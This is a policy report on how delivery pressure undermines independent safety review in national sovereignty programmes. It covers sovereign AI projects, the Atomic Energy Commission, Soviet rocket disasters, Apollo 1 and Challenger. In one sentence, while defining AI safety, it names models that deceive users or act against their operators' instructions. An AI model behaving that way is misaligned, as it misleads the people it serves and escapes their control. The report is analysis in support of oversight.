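# Speed and Safety Review in Sovereignty-Driven National AI Programmes

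## What a sovereignty programme is and what makes a safety review independent

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence whose computing power, models or data a state backs to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Governments have long built rockets, reactors, chips and supercomputers for national independence, security or a lead over rivals, and this report calls all such efforts, including sovereign AI, "sovereignty programmes". Every such programme has a delivery body, which is the ministry, agency or company that will be blamed if results are late. Many of the technologies can also do serious harm, so somebody has to judge when one is ready to build, launch or release. If the delivery body makes that judgement, the people checking for danger have also promised a delivery date.

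### From self-reliance to dominance

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a "harder" version, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government accepts dependencies but keeps some control over them. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the harder version "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because the supply chain runs from minerals and energy through chips and networks to data, models and trained people, and a few suppliers control the choke points.

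Motives vary too. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, finds that Vietnam wants growth, Indonesia wants models that work in its own languages, and the United Arab Emirates wants to profit from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. In its account, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems. The American government is open about this aim. A White House order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the government's web page for its *AI Action Plan* describes a race for that dominance.

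A ministry that adapts an existing foreign model to its own language usually adds little new danger because the model is already publicly available, though further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards. A government that wants the most capable system in the world is trying to create abilities nobody has tested before, and it is also the government most likely to believe that a month's delay helps a rival.

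The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the fullest count of sovereignty programmes of the self-reliance kind. It lists a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material public investment into domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Of these, 41 were new since January 2026. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that share out computing time, made up 80 percent of the new projects, up from 62 percent in the previous half-year.

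These totals make the movement look broader than it is. Four in ten of the countries back only one project each, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's home page, attributes nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Many projects also still depend on other countries. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, and the chip designer Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. About 40 percent of the model projects now train a model from scratch, but CNAS judges that all of those models lag far behind the frontier.

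CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the best available list of sovereign AI projects, but it cannot show how many of them had a safety review. It records each project's purpose, hardware, licence, budget, sponsor and partners, and has no entry for whether anyone examined the harm the project could do. It also excludes purely regulatory schemes and leaves out the United States and China. The most ambitious programmes are therefore missing, including the Genesis Mission, the American government's AI-for-science effort.

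The large share of infrastructure projects further complicates the question. A data centre by itself poses few of the dangers people associate with advanced AI. Those dangers come from what its users train and run. For most new projects, the relevant decision is therefore who gets computing time and on what conditions, and that decision recurs for years after the data centre opens.

### Reviews of harm and other kinds of checking

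A safety review examines what harm a system could do, to inform a decision about whether to build, launch or release it, whereas a programme audit examines cost, schedule, fraud or technical merit. Governments are practised at audits, and a thorough one can look like a safety review from the outside without covering the same risks. An auditor might establish that a ministry paid a fair price for its processors, that the processors arrived in June, and that the finished model beat its target score on a language test, without checking whether the model will help a user make a nerve agent.

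People also confuse "safe" with "secure". AI safety concerns what a model does, including whether it helps people with dangerous work, deceives its users, or acts against the instructions of those who run it. Security concerns who can get at the system's data and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Sovereignty programmes tend to be good at security because fear of foreign access is one of the reasons they exist. Chatham House describes growing worry, even among American allies, about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data stored abroad. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion entry in the CNAS index, addresses that kind of worry by providing computing inside the emirate. The Swiss canton of Ticino had a comparable need when it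 adapted Apertus, Switzerland's publicly backed model, to translate confidential documents.

Both are sensible goals, but neither is evidence of how the models behave. Apertus shows how far the two can differ. Its makers released it openly, so there are no secret weights to guard and nobody can recall it if a dangerous ability turns up later. For an open model, nearly all the protection has to come from pre-release testing, which checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get the model.

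Some governments have created AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without regulatory powers. Britain's AI Security Institute is one. Even an institute with excellent staff can depend on others to give it access to a model and to act on its findings.

Tran (2026) approaches the same problem from public administration in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and institutional learning. Tran asks whether a ministry can evaluate a system without relying on its supplier, and whether evidence of a fault reaches a body with the authority to demand a correction. Tran finds that the figures on national AI capacity published by the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank describe resources and leave the second question largely unmeasured. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular government can change course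 has to look at particular decisions.

### Five questions to put to a reviewer

A reviewer is independent if the delivery body does not control its appointment, funding or findings. This definition is easy to satisfy on paper, so it helps to break it into questions with checkable answers. The examples below are invented and concern a ministry that is about to release a national language model.

| Question | A reviewer that passes | A reviewer that fails |
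|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | Parliament sets its budget and names its head for a fixed term | The ministry hires it on a contract that comes up for renewal every year |
| What may it see? | It tests the finished model with the filters off and reads the developer's own test results | It gets a demonstration and a set of slides |
| Does it report before the decision? | Its report reaches the minister while the release date is still open | It starts work the week after the launch |
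| Can it stop or delay the release? | The ministry cannot release the model without its signature | It makes recommendations, which the ministry may ignore |
| May it publish? | It publishes its findings, minus narrow cuts for security | The ministry owns the report and keeps it |

Most real reviewers pass some of these tests and fail others, and some failures matter more than others. A veto is little use to a reviewer who sees only slides. A right to publish can partly make up for the lack of a veto, because a minister has to explain overriding a public warning but not a private one. A reviewer with secure funding but no early access can investigate an accident well, but only after it has happened.

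### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1954 Congress opened reactor technology to private firms and left the AEC with three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, encouraging civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *Containing the Atom*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the third job, records that the first two took most of the AEC's attention and resources.

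The early US nuclear power programme was a sovereignty programme, although it was not called one. Forecasts at the time showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) attributes the urgency largely to fear of falling behind other countries, Britain to some extent and the Soviet Union above all. In 1953, Atomic Energy Commission member Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race".

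The AEC licensed reactors in two steps, first with a permit to build and later with a licence to operate. Applications went to the AEC's own staff and then to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, before the commissioners decided. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The panel concluded that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that this one could run at that site without danger to the public, and it doubted that the information would be available within the group's timetable.

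That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, came under attack at a budget hearing over slow progress. To show progress was being made, Strauss told the congressmen that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray disclosed the panel's doubts to Congress. The AEC then refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only on condition of confidentiality.

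On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional", which meant that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence. But he said that assurance of the reactor's safety might take some time, and that waiting for it "might delay a very important program".

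The panel reported before the decision and saw the evidence the company could offer, which was inadequate. It could not stop the permit or publish its findings, and its members were consultants with no statutory standing. The public learned of their doubts because one commissioner broke with the other commissioners.

Congress fixed part of this in 1957. It gave the panel a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor, though the commissioners still made the final decision. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because the same bill included an insurance scheme for reactor owners that it badly wanted.

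The AEC kept its old habits after the reform. In experiments on a small mock-up of a reactor core in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out through the same break that had drained the core, which suggested that emergency cooling might fail. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in many ways, and the result was far from conclusive. Still, Walker recounts that the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support its breeder programme. It had also moved money from safety research on existing designs to breeders, over the complaints of the expert panel and its own regulatory staff.

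The AEC's staff wrote careful rules and imposed requirements that the industry disliked, and the agency never promised that accidents could not happen. Walker does not portray the agency as reckless, and judges that it saw growth as more immediate than safety but not more important. This fairly describes schedule pressure, in which the push to meet a date leads people to accept risks they would otherwise examine.

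By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Critics saw a conflict of interest in one agency doing both, while Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The U.S. Congress's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC and declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The Act also lists energy self-sufficiency among its aims. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of both successors to 19 January 1975, with the NRC responsible for regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration for the rest.

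The split made the NRC the final arbiter on regulatory questions, and Walker considers its safety judgements less vulnerable to being overridden for the sake of development. But the NRC could still miss warning signs. After half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, it recognised that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that nobody had put the reports together.

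### How much delay a review is worth

Vance's argument has some merit, because delay costs money and a long enough review will cost more than it saves. A simple calculation with entirely invented numbers illustrates where that point lies.

Suppose that a failure would do $10 billion of damage, and that a review, including whatever repairs follow from it, would lower the chance of failure from 5 percent to 3 percent. The review is then worth 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million. If each month of delay costs $50 million in lost benefits, it pays for itself as long as it takes less than four months:

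> longest worthwhile delay = (fall in the chance of failure × loss) ÷ monthly cost of delay

Four months is the break-even point and not a target; the same findings in two months would be better.

Suppose the decision instead falls to a delivery body that bears a tenth of the loss, through a cancelled budget and some ended careers, while the public bears the rest. If the body still bears the full cost of delay, the review is worth only $20 million to it, and it will stop the review after 0.4 months, or about twelve days. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because the body bears the full cost of delay but only a small share of the loss. If it bore a tenth of each, it would stop after four months, like everyone else.

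The 1957 insurance scheme moved real reactor owners in this direction. The government underwrote $500 million of cover per reactor on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer. A General Electric executive had told Congress that without such a law the company would stop work on a plant already under construction. The scheme could benefit victims, but it also meant that the firms choosing how fast to build would bear less of the cost of a disaster.

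A race works on the other side of the fraction. If officials believe that a rival's progress raises the cost of delay to $200 million a month, the limit for society as a whole falls from four months to one. For the delivery body with its tenth of the loss, it falls to about three days. The belief may be correct, in which case a one-month limit is the right one and an independent reviewer with the same figures ought to accept it. The trouble is that the cost of falling behind is much harder to estimate than the cost of idle engineers, and the estimate usually comes from the people who want to proceed. Vance did not offer a figure at all. (Formal race models go a step further and let the chance of failure itself rise as the competitors hurry.)

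The calculation also depends on the review being effective. The fall from 5 percent to 3 happens only if the reviewer sees enough to find the fault, finds it in time, and can get somebody to act. If the reviewer lacks access or the delivery body ignores the result, the fall may shrink to nothing, and so may the delay worth accepting for it. Officials who complain that such a review wasted a month are probably right.

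## The space race, 1957 to 1969

The space race between the Soviet Union and the United States began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and peaked in July 1969, when two Americans walked on the Moon. Both governments treated success in space as proof of national strength and set many of their dates for prestige. Soviet leaders wanted launches in time for political anniversaries, and in 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Fatal accidents later stopped crewed flights in both countries for well over a year, so this is one of the few sovereignty programmes in which the effects of a delay are fairly easy to measure.

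### The explosion at Baikonur in 1960

The R-16 was a long-range missile, not a space rocket, but it was part of the same rivalry and stood at Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan from which the first cosmonauts later flew. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was waiting anxiously for it. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who headed its development, insisted on a test launch before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

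On 24 October the second-stage engine ignited on the pad while soldiers and engineers were gathered around the fuelled missile. The engine ruptured the first stage and started an enormous fire. Most people ran for the perimeter, where the security fence trapped them. Nedelin died near the base of the missile.

The engineers knew about the danger. The propellants were corrosive and toxic, and according to the encyclopaedia entry *Nedelin catastrophe* the launch procedures had safety requirements to deal with them, but Nedelin wanted to launch before the anniversary. He had the authority to wait, but he was also the person pressing for the date. The delivery body in the earlier break-even calculation bore a tenth of the loss, whereas Nedelin risked his own life by standing beside the missile, and he still misjudged the danger.

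Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, arrived the day after the accident and promised an investigation but no trials. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports that the investigation assigned no official blame, though according to the encyclopaedia entry one man, I. A. Doroshenko, was held responsible. The authorities told the victims' families to keep quiet and announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

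A garbled account of the disaster reached Western readers in 1965. A press clipping in the CIA's files relays the account of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who had spied for the West, which said the missile used a "nuclear propellant". The magazine *Ogonyok* ran the first account in the official Soviet press in 1989. Historians have since worked from eyewitness recollections and released documents, and they still disagree about the death toll. A state commission report counted 78 dead, 74 at the site and four in hospital, according to *Nedelin catastrophe*. The Space Review, an online magazine, calls the number unknown and gives estimates from 60 to 150.

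### Soyuz 1

By early 1967 no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions in that time. The Soviet Union responded with Soyuz, a new spacecraft meant to rehearse procedures for a Moon landing. It planned to launch Vladimir Komarov alone in one Soyuz and three more cosmonauts in another a day later, dock the two craft, and have two of the three climb across to Komarov's.

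The Space Review's *Fifty years later* is the best account of Komarov's Soyuz flight. It relies on archive recordings of his radio traffic, the diaries of two men in charge, and memoirs. The design bureau, under its chief designer Vasilii Mishin, had already attempted three Soyuz flights without a crew. The first craft lost its orientation on re-entry and was destroyed. An explosion during the second launch attempt wrecked the pad. Recovery teams found the third craft at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

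In February and March 1967, Mishin's deputies asked each engineering team whether another uncrewed flight, the obvious next step, was necessary. Most teams said no, but Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief at the bureau, objected that the strengthened heat shield had not been tested enough. In March General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the crew of Apollo 1 and that the Soviet Union was not in such a hurry. On 25 March he told the commission managing the defence industry that he and his colleagues had "full confidence" in the crewed flight.

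On 14 April the technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two craft to the State Commission, the temporary body that oversaw the mission. The next day, according to The Space Review, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was "not fully confident" the programme would succeed but saw no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch".

Many retellings give a larger figure of 203 design faults. That figure comes from interviews that Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer, gave long afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the 101 faults reported at a meeting before the launch. Even the count of 101 is hard to interpret, because it covers two spacecraft and mixes television faults with orientation faults.

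The same caution applies to the best-known story about the flight, in which Yuri Gagarin, Komarov's backup, warned the leadership in writing and Komarov flew to save his friend. The historian Asif Siddiqi told BBVA OpenMind, in *The Hero of Soyuz 1 Between Myth and Reality*, that there is no reliable evidence that Gagarin complained about defects. Mishin's notes, as cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *First Fatal Spaceflight*, instead show Komarov himself pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible.

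Several people could have postponed the launch, including Mishin; Kerim Kerimov, who chaired the State Commission; Leonid Smirnov, who headed the defence-industry commission; and Dmitrii Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary who oversaw the space programme. All of them were accountable for delivery. Ustinov and Brezhnev, by now general secretary, wanted the flight, and May Day was approaching. Prudnikov and two others objected at different stages, but majority votes overruled them. In a 1990 interview, Mishin complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had led his deputies into errors. He had recommended the flight himself, so he had reason to deny this.

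Komarov took off on 23 April. One solar panel failed to open, the orientation sensors malfunctioned, and the commission cancelled the second launch. After more than a day in orbit, Komarov oriented the craft by hand, fired the engine correctly and began his descent, but the main parachute stuck in its container.

The official explanation is that air pressure trapped the main parachute, which was tightly packed in a cylindrical container inside the cabin. When the lid came off at about 9.5 kilometres, the pressure in the container suddenly dropped to that of the air outside, while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. The difference squeezed the container's walls inwards, and the small parachute meant to pull out the main one was not strong enough to do so. The backup parachute tangled with the small one, and the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

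None of the three uncrewed craft could have exposed this fault. Two never came down through the atmosphere intact, and the hole in the third had equalised the pressure. At least four drop tests had gone well. The Space Review notes that not even the dissenters had considered a parachute failure, so a reviewer with full access to the same files might have missed it too. But Prudnikov's objection was a reason to fly one more uncrewed craft, which would have had a good chance of revealing the fault. The argument for waiting did not depend on knowing what would go wrong. The second craft probably had the same defect, so if the first day in orbit had gone smoothly and the second craft had launched, four people could have died instead of one.

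Ustinov, who had wanted the flight, set up and directed the government inquiry. Viktor Utkin, the head of a flight-research institute outside Mishin's bureau, led the group investigating the landing and had a probable cause by 20 June. Mishin and one of the deputies who had recommended a crewed flight sat on the commission. According to a rival explanation that circulated among engineers, workers at the bureau's factory had baked the capsule's heat-protection coating without covering the parachute container, which left its inside rough and sticky. Boris Chertok, another of Mishin's deputies, published that explanation in the 1990s, and some of the factory's workers angrily denied it. The commission recommended a conical container with polished walls, which would help whichever explanation was correct. The parachute designer lost his job, although his organisation was not at fault under the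 rival explanation.

The public learned of Komarov's death the same day, 24 April, much sooner than in 1960. A CIA memorandum from that day, *Death of Soviet Cosmonaut Komarov* (1967), summarised Moscow's broadcasts. But The Space Review found that Ustinov had edited the announcement, which came after twelve hours of silence. The announcement said the flight had been successful until the parachute cords twisted, and left out the faults in orbit.

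### The Apollo 1 fire

NASA's disaster came three months earlier, on 27 January 1967, during a rehearsal on the ground. Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were sealed inside an Apollo command module on top of its rocket at Cape Kennedy, about three weeks before their planned flight. NASA called the mission Apollo 204 at the time and later renamed it Apollo 1.

During the rehearsal, the cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. Oxygen makes up about a fifth of ordinary air and contributes roughly 3 pounds of its pressure, so the crew was sitting in more than five times the usual oxygen pressure. Many materials that would only smoulder in air burn fiercely in those conditions. In space the cabin would have held pure oxygen at only 5 pounds, so the rehearsal was in this respect more dangerous than the flight would have been.

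Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, although NASA had reason to know the danger of oxygen fires. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) points out that serious oxygen fires had happened elsewhere and that NASA had itself commissioned research on them. But two earlier crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, had used pure oxygen without a fire, and the committee concluded that hundreds of hours of successful tests had made everyone complacent.

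NASA officials told the committee that a fire needs oxygen, something to burn and a source of ignition, and that they believed they had removed every source of ignition. Because of that belief, the designers left out a fire extinguisher, whose fumes could harm a crew out of their suits, and rejected a quick-opening hatch, which might open by accident in space. Both trade-offs were reasonable if there was no chance of a fire.

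The most probable cause was an electric arc near the floor. The fire ruptured the cabin about 15 seconds after the crew reported it. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove under good conditions, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers got it off after nearly five minutes, and the first firemen arrived after almost nine. The astronauts had died from breathing toxic gases.

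NASA's administrator, James Webb, appointed a review board the same day. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and the other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. Webb argued that only people who knew Apollo could investigate it properly. The board included the engineering director of the centre responsible for the spacecraft, the head of reliability and quality in the Apollo programme office, and the director of spacecraft operations at the launch site, who were all partly investigating their own departments. A chronology on the website Apollo Explorer records that Frank Long, from the president's science advisory committee, left the board within a week. Reporters predicted that the full story would never come out, according to the site's copy of *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history.

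The board did better than expected. It took the spacecraft apart, set up 21 working panels and reported on 5 April. It called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and criticised the wiring, the workmanship and NASA's management. Investigators had found a wrench socket left inside the spacecraft. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, quotes the finding that mattered most to the safety staff there, which was that the organisations responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". The Senate committee judged the board thorough and objective, and cited its criticism of NASA as evidence.

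### The Phillips review and the hearings

Unlike Congress, the board's members already knew about a review of North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft and one stage of the Moon rocket. General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had led a team through the company's factories in late 1965. NASA said it made the visit because of the contractor's "continual failure" to make enough progress. Phillips sent the company a severe critique on 19 December 1965.

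Phillips's review was a programme audit of cost, schedule and management, and NASA testified that its findings had nothing to do with the fire. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, in its note on a Senate staff summary of the critique, also sees little direct connection. But the same poor workmanship that delays a spacecraft can also start a fire in it. In their additional views to the committee's report, Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy noted that the spacecraft which burned had been on the production line during the inspection, and that some of Phillips's conclusions resembled the board's. They did not claim that the problems Phillips found had led to the fire.

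Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review at a hearing on 27 February 1967. One NASA official replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." Congress eventually obtained the document through an unofficial source. NASA and the contractor then argued over whether it was a report or just a set of notes, although Mondale pointed out that it was described as a report ten times in its own text. Webb may not have been hiding it, since NASA now says he was apparently unaware that it existed.

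The hearings uncovered Phillips's findings, which NASA had given to the review board. The board had used them as it saw fit but had not made them public. Congress wanted to know why nobody had told it that the main contractor was in trouble while it kept approving Apollo's budget. Brooke and Percy worried that the contractor's problems might never have come to light without the fire, so they proposed a rule requiring NASA to report any major contract that was heading for a 15 percent cost overrun or had needed an exceptional review like Phillips's.

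Astronaut Frank Borman, a member of the board, told the U.S. Senate that he had never seen NASA knowingly sacrifice crew safety, and that "the crew is the real review board", because astronauts could refuse to get in. Astronauts have a real veto and every reason to use it, but it works only against dangers they can see. The committee listed the astronauts among the hundreds of trained people who had failed to recognise the test as hazardous.

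### The redesign and the safety panel

NASA moved all crewed flights to a newer version of the spacecraft, which already included some of the changes the board wanted. Engineers designed a quick-opening hatch and strictly limited which flammable materials could be in the cabin and where they could go. The committee considered these limits the most important improvement. After further tests, NASA replaced the pure oxygen used in the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen. It kept pure oxygen in space, partly because a mixture could give astronauts the bends if the cabin lost pressure quickly.

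Webb, the head of NASA, admitted in testimony in November 1967 that some of this had been available before the fire, but that NASA "could not incorporate [it] without major change in the whole schedule".

NASA created a flight safety office separate from the office running the flights, but decisions about exceptions still went up the programme's own chain of command. *Race with the Decade*, a chapter of NASA's history of the spacecraft, describes how the chairman of a materials review board in Houston questioned a decision to leave most of the electrical cable unwrapped. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme there, reminded him that the board could only make recommendations. Low then had his own control board assess all exceptions and sent them to Phillips for a final decision.

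Congress wanted people from outside the agency to review safety at NASA. On 28 June 1967 the House voted 239 to 157 to send NASA's funding bill back so that a safety panel could be added (Voteview). As a result, section 6 of *Public Law 90-67* (1967) established the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Many accounts date the panel to 1968 because the act authorised money for fiscal year 1968 and the first members took their seats during that fiscal year.

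NASA's administrator would appoint up to nine members to the panel for six-year terms. No more than four could be NASA employees, and the members would choose their own chairman. The law required them to review safety studies and plans "referred to" them and to advise the administrator about hazards. This wording let NASA decide what the panel reviewed. The agency's own instruction, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (1967), was broader. It promised the panel all the information it needed, along with visits to NASA and contractor sites, which the administrator would arrange. The panel's staff were NASA employees who took direction from its chairman. The panel reported to the administrator and had no power to stop anything.

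The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2002) lists its first members from 1968, so the panel had no part in the main redesign decisions of 1967. Its record in the shuttle years is a better test of whether advice was enough.

### Who could have said no

The table compares the main reviewing bodies. The State Commission approved the launch of Soyuz 1, and Ustinov's commission investigated the crash.

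| Question | State Commission | Ustinov's commission | Apollo 204 board | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The Soviet government | Ustinov, who oversaw the programme | NASA | NASA, for six-year terms |
| What may it see? | What the designers reported, including 101 anomalies | The wreckage and new experiments | The wreckage, the records and new tests | What it needs, with visits arranged by NASA |
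| Does it report before the decision? | Yes | Only before the next crewed flight | Only before the next crewed flight | Yes, if NASA consults it in time |
| Can it stop or delay? | Yes | No sign that it could by itself | No | No |
| May it publish? | No | No | Yes, through NASA | The law gave it no such right; annual reports date from 1971 |

The State Commission had the clearest power to stop a flight, but its job was to get the flight launched. Soviet arrangements were even weaker in 1960, because Nedelin both managed the launch and judged whether it was safe, and nobody published the findings on that year's launch-pad explosion for decades. Before the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA also relied on its own engineers, managers and crews to judge whether a test was safe.

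Congress was more independent than any of the four bodies. NASA did not appoint members of Congress, and they could hold public hearings and cut the agency's budget. But they depended on NASA to tell them where to look, and they learned about Phillips's review more than a year after it took place.

### Measuring the delay

NASA had planned to launch Grissom's crew in mid-February 1967. The first crewed Apollo flight, Apollo 7, took off on 11 October 1968, nearly 20 months after that date and more than 20 months after the fire. The review board took 68 days, about a ninth of the time between the fire and the flight. Most of the rest was spent rebuilding the spacecraft, which took longer than NASA had expected. In May 1967 a senior official had told the Senate to expect a delay of about a year.

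The estimated cost of Apollo rose 2 percent, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, mostly because the launch schedule had lengthened. Even so, Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, with five months of the decade left.

The 20-month pause in crewed flights delayed the Moon landing by less than 20 months, because NASA kept flying without crews while the command module was redesigned, and other essential equipment was not ready anyway. The Saturn V rocket first flew in November 1967 and the lunar landing craft in January 1968. A programme with no other work to do during a pause would lose more time.

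The 20-month gap includes the consequences of the accident, so it also doesn't measure the delay that a safety review before the fire would have caused. Classifying the rehearsal as hazardous would have put firemen and rescue equipment nearby with little delay, but the hatch took 90 seconds to open and the fire burst the cabin in 15, so they might not have saved anyone. A different hatch, fewer flammable materials and a safer atmosphere were more likely to have saved the crew, and Webb's testimony suggests that at least some of these changes would have caused a serious delay. A good reviewer in 1966 would have had to ask for time that NASA did not want to give.

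The Senate committee thought Apollo's deadline was useful, because without one the work would have taken more and more time and money. It also said that safety should come first even if NASA missed the date. Brooke and Percy went further and wrote that a landing in the 1970s "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". If Congress and NASA had taken that view before the fire, a delay would have seemed much less harmful.

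The Soviet Union stopped crewed flights for a similar time. Its next crewed Soyuz flew on 26 October 1968, 18 months after Komarov's death and two weeks after Apollo 7 launched. The party secretary ran the Soviet inquiry without public hearings, and both countries had to redesign a spacecraft after a fatal accident. Open scrutiny therefore does not seem to explain much of NASA's delay.

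## Space agencies after Apollo, 1970 to 2026

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA had a flight safety office and an outside advisory panel, neither of which could stop a launch. It then lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and in 2024 it came close to losing control of a Boeing capsule with two astronauts aboard. Investigators published detailed findings each time, so readers can check whether the oversight NASA built after one accident was still working when the next one happened.

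### The night before Challenger

The shuttle, a reusable spaceplane, first flew in 1981. The US government had made it the main launcher for military and scientific satellites, and NASA planned to increase flights from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. Two solid-fuel boosters lifted it off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold.

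On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. That was the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when hot gas had blown past an O-ring. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed the reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and returned to approve the launch. The next morning a booster joint leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

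President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that the launch decision was based on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, and that NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass key shuttle managers. The officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol's engineers had initially advised against launching.

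Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference before the Challenger launch, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Rogers Commission noticed only after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them, and it called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". At Marshall, the safety and quality office reported to the directorate whose work it was supposed to check.

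Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote an appendix comparing estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, and managers 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39 percent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, it would have been less than 1 in a million.

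The gap between the estimates also changes how much delay looks worthwhile. With the invented $10 billion loss from the earlier break-even calculation, a review that removed all the risk would be worth $100 million per flight on the engineers' estimate and $100,000 on the managers'. Managers who sincerely believed their estimate would have had no reason to hold a launch for anything that cost more than $100,000.

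NASA redesigned the joint and created a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator, one of its most senior ranks, who reported directly to the head of the agency. By February 1988 that office had published *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), a study intended for later programmes. The shuttle flew again on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident.

### How a warning becomes normal

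The O-ring problem was years old by the time Challenger launched in January 1986. The Rogers Commission traced it to a faulty joint design that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise as a problem, then failed to fix, and finally treated as an acceptable risk.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the same records and named this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The term means that people in an organisation come to accept as normal something that was a fault by their own earlier standards. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, some did and eroded one. After engineers studied the damage and concluded that a ring could survive much more, NASA formally accepted the risk and flew again. When erosion recurred, engineers had a precedent for accepting it, and each successful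 flight widened the range of damage they considered normal.

Vaughan and the commission differ over blame. The commission described managers who played down a problem in their briefings. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules and had made each decision together on the evidence they had. If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement would not have helped much, but a reviewer who had not been involved in the earlier decisions and who compared the damage with the original design would have helped.

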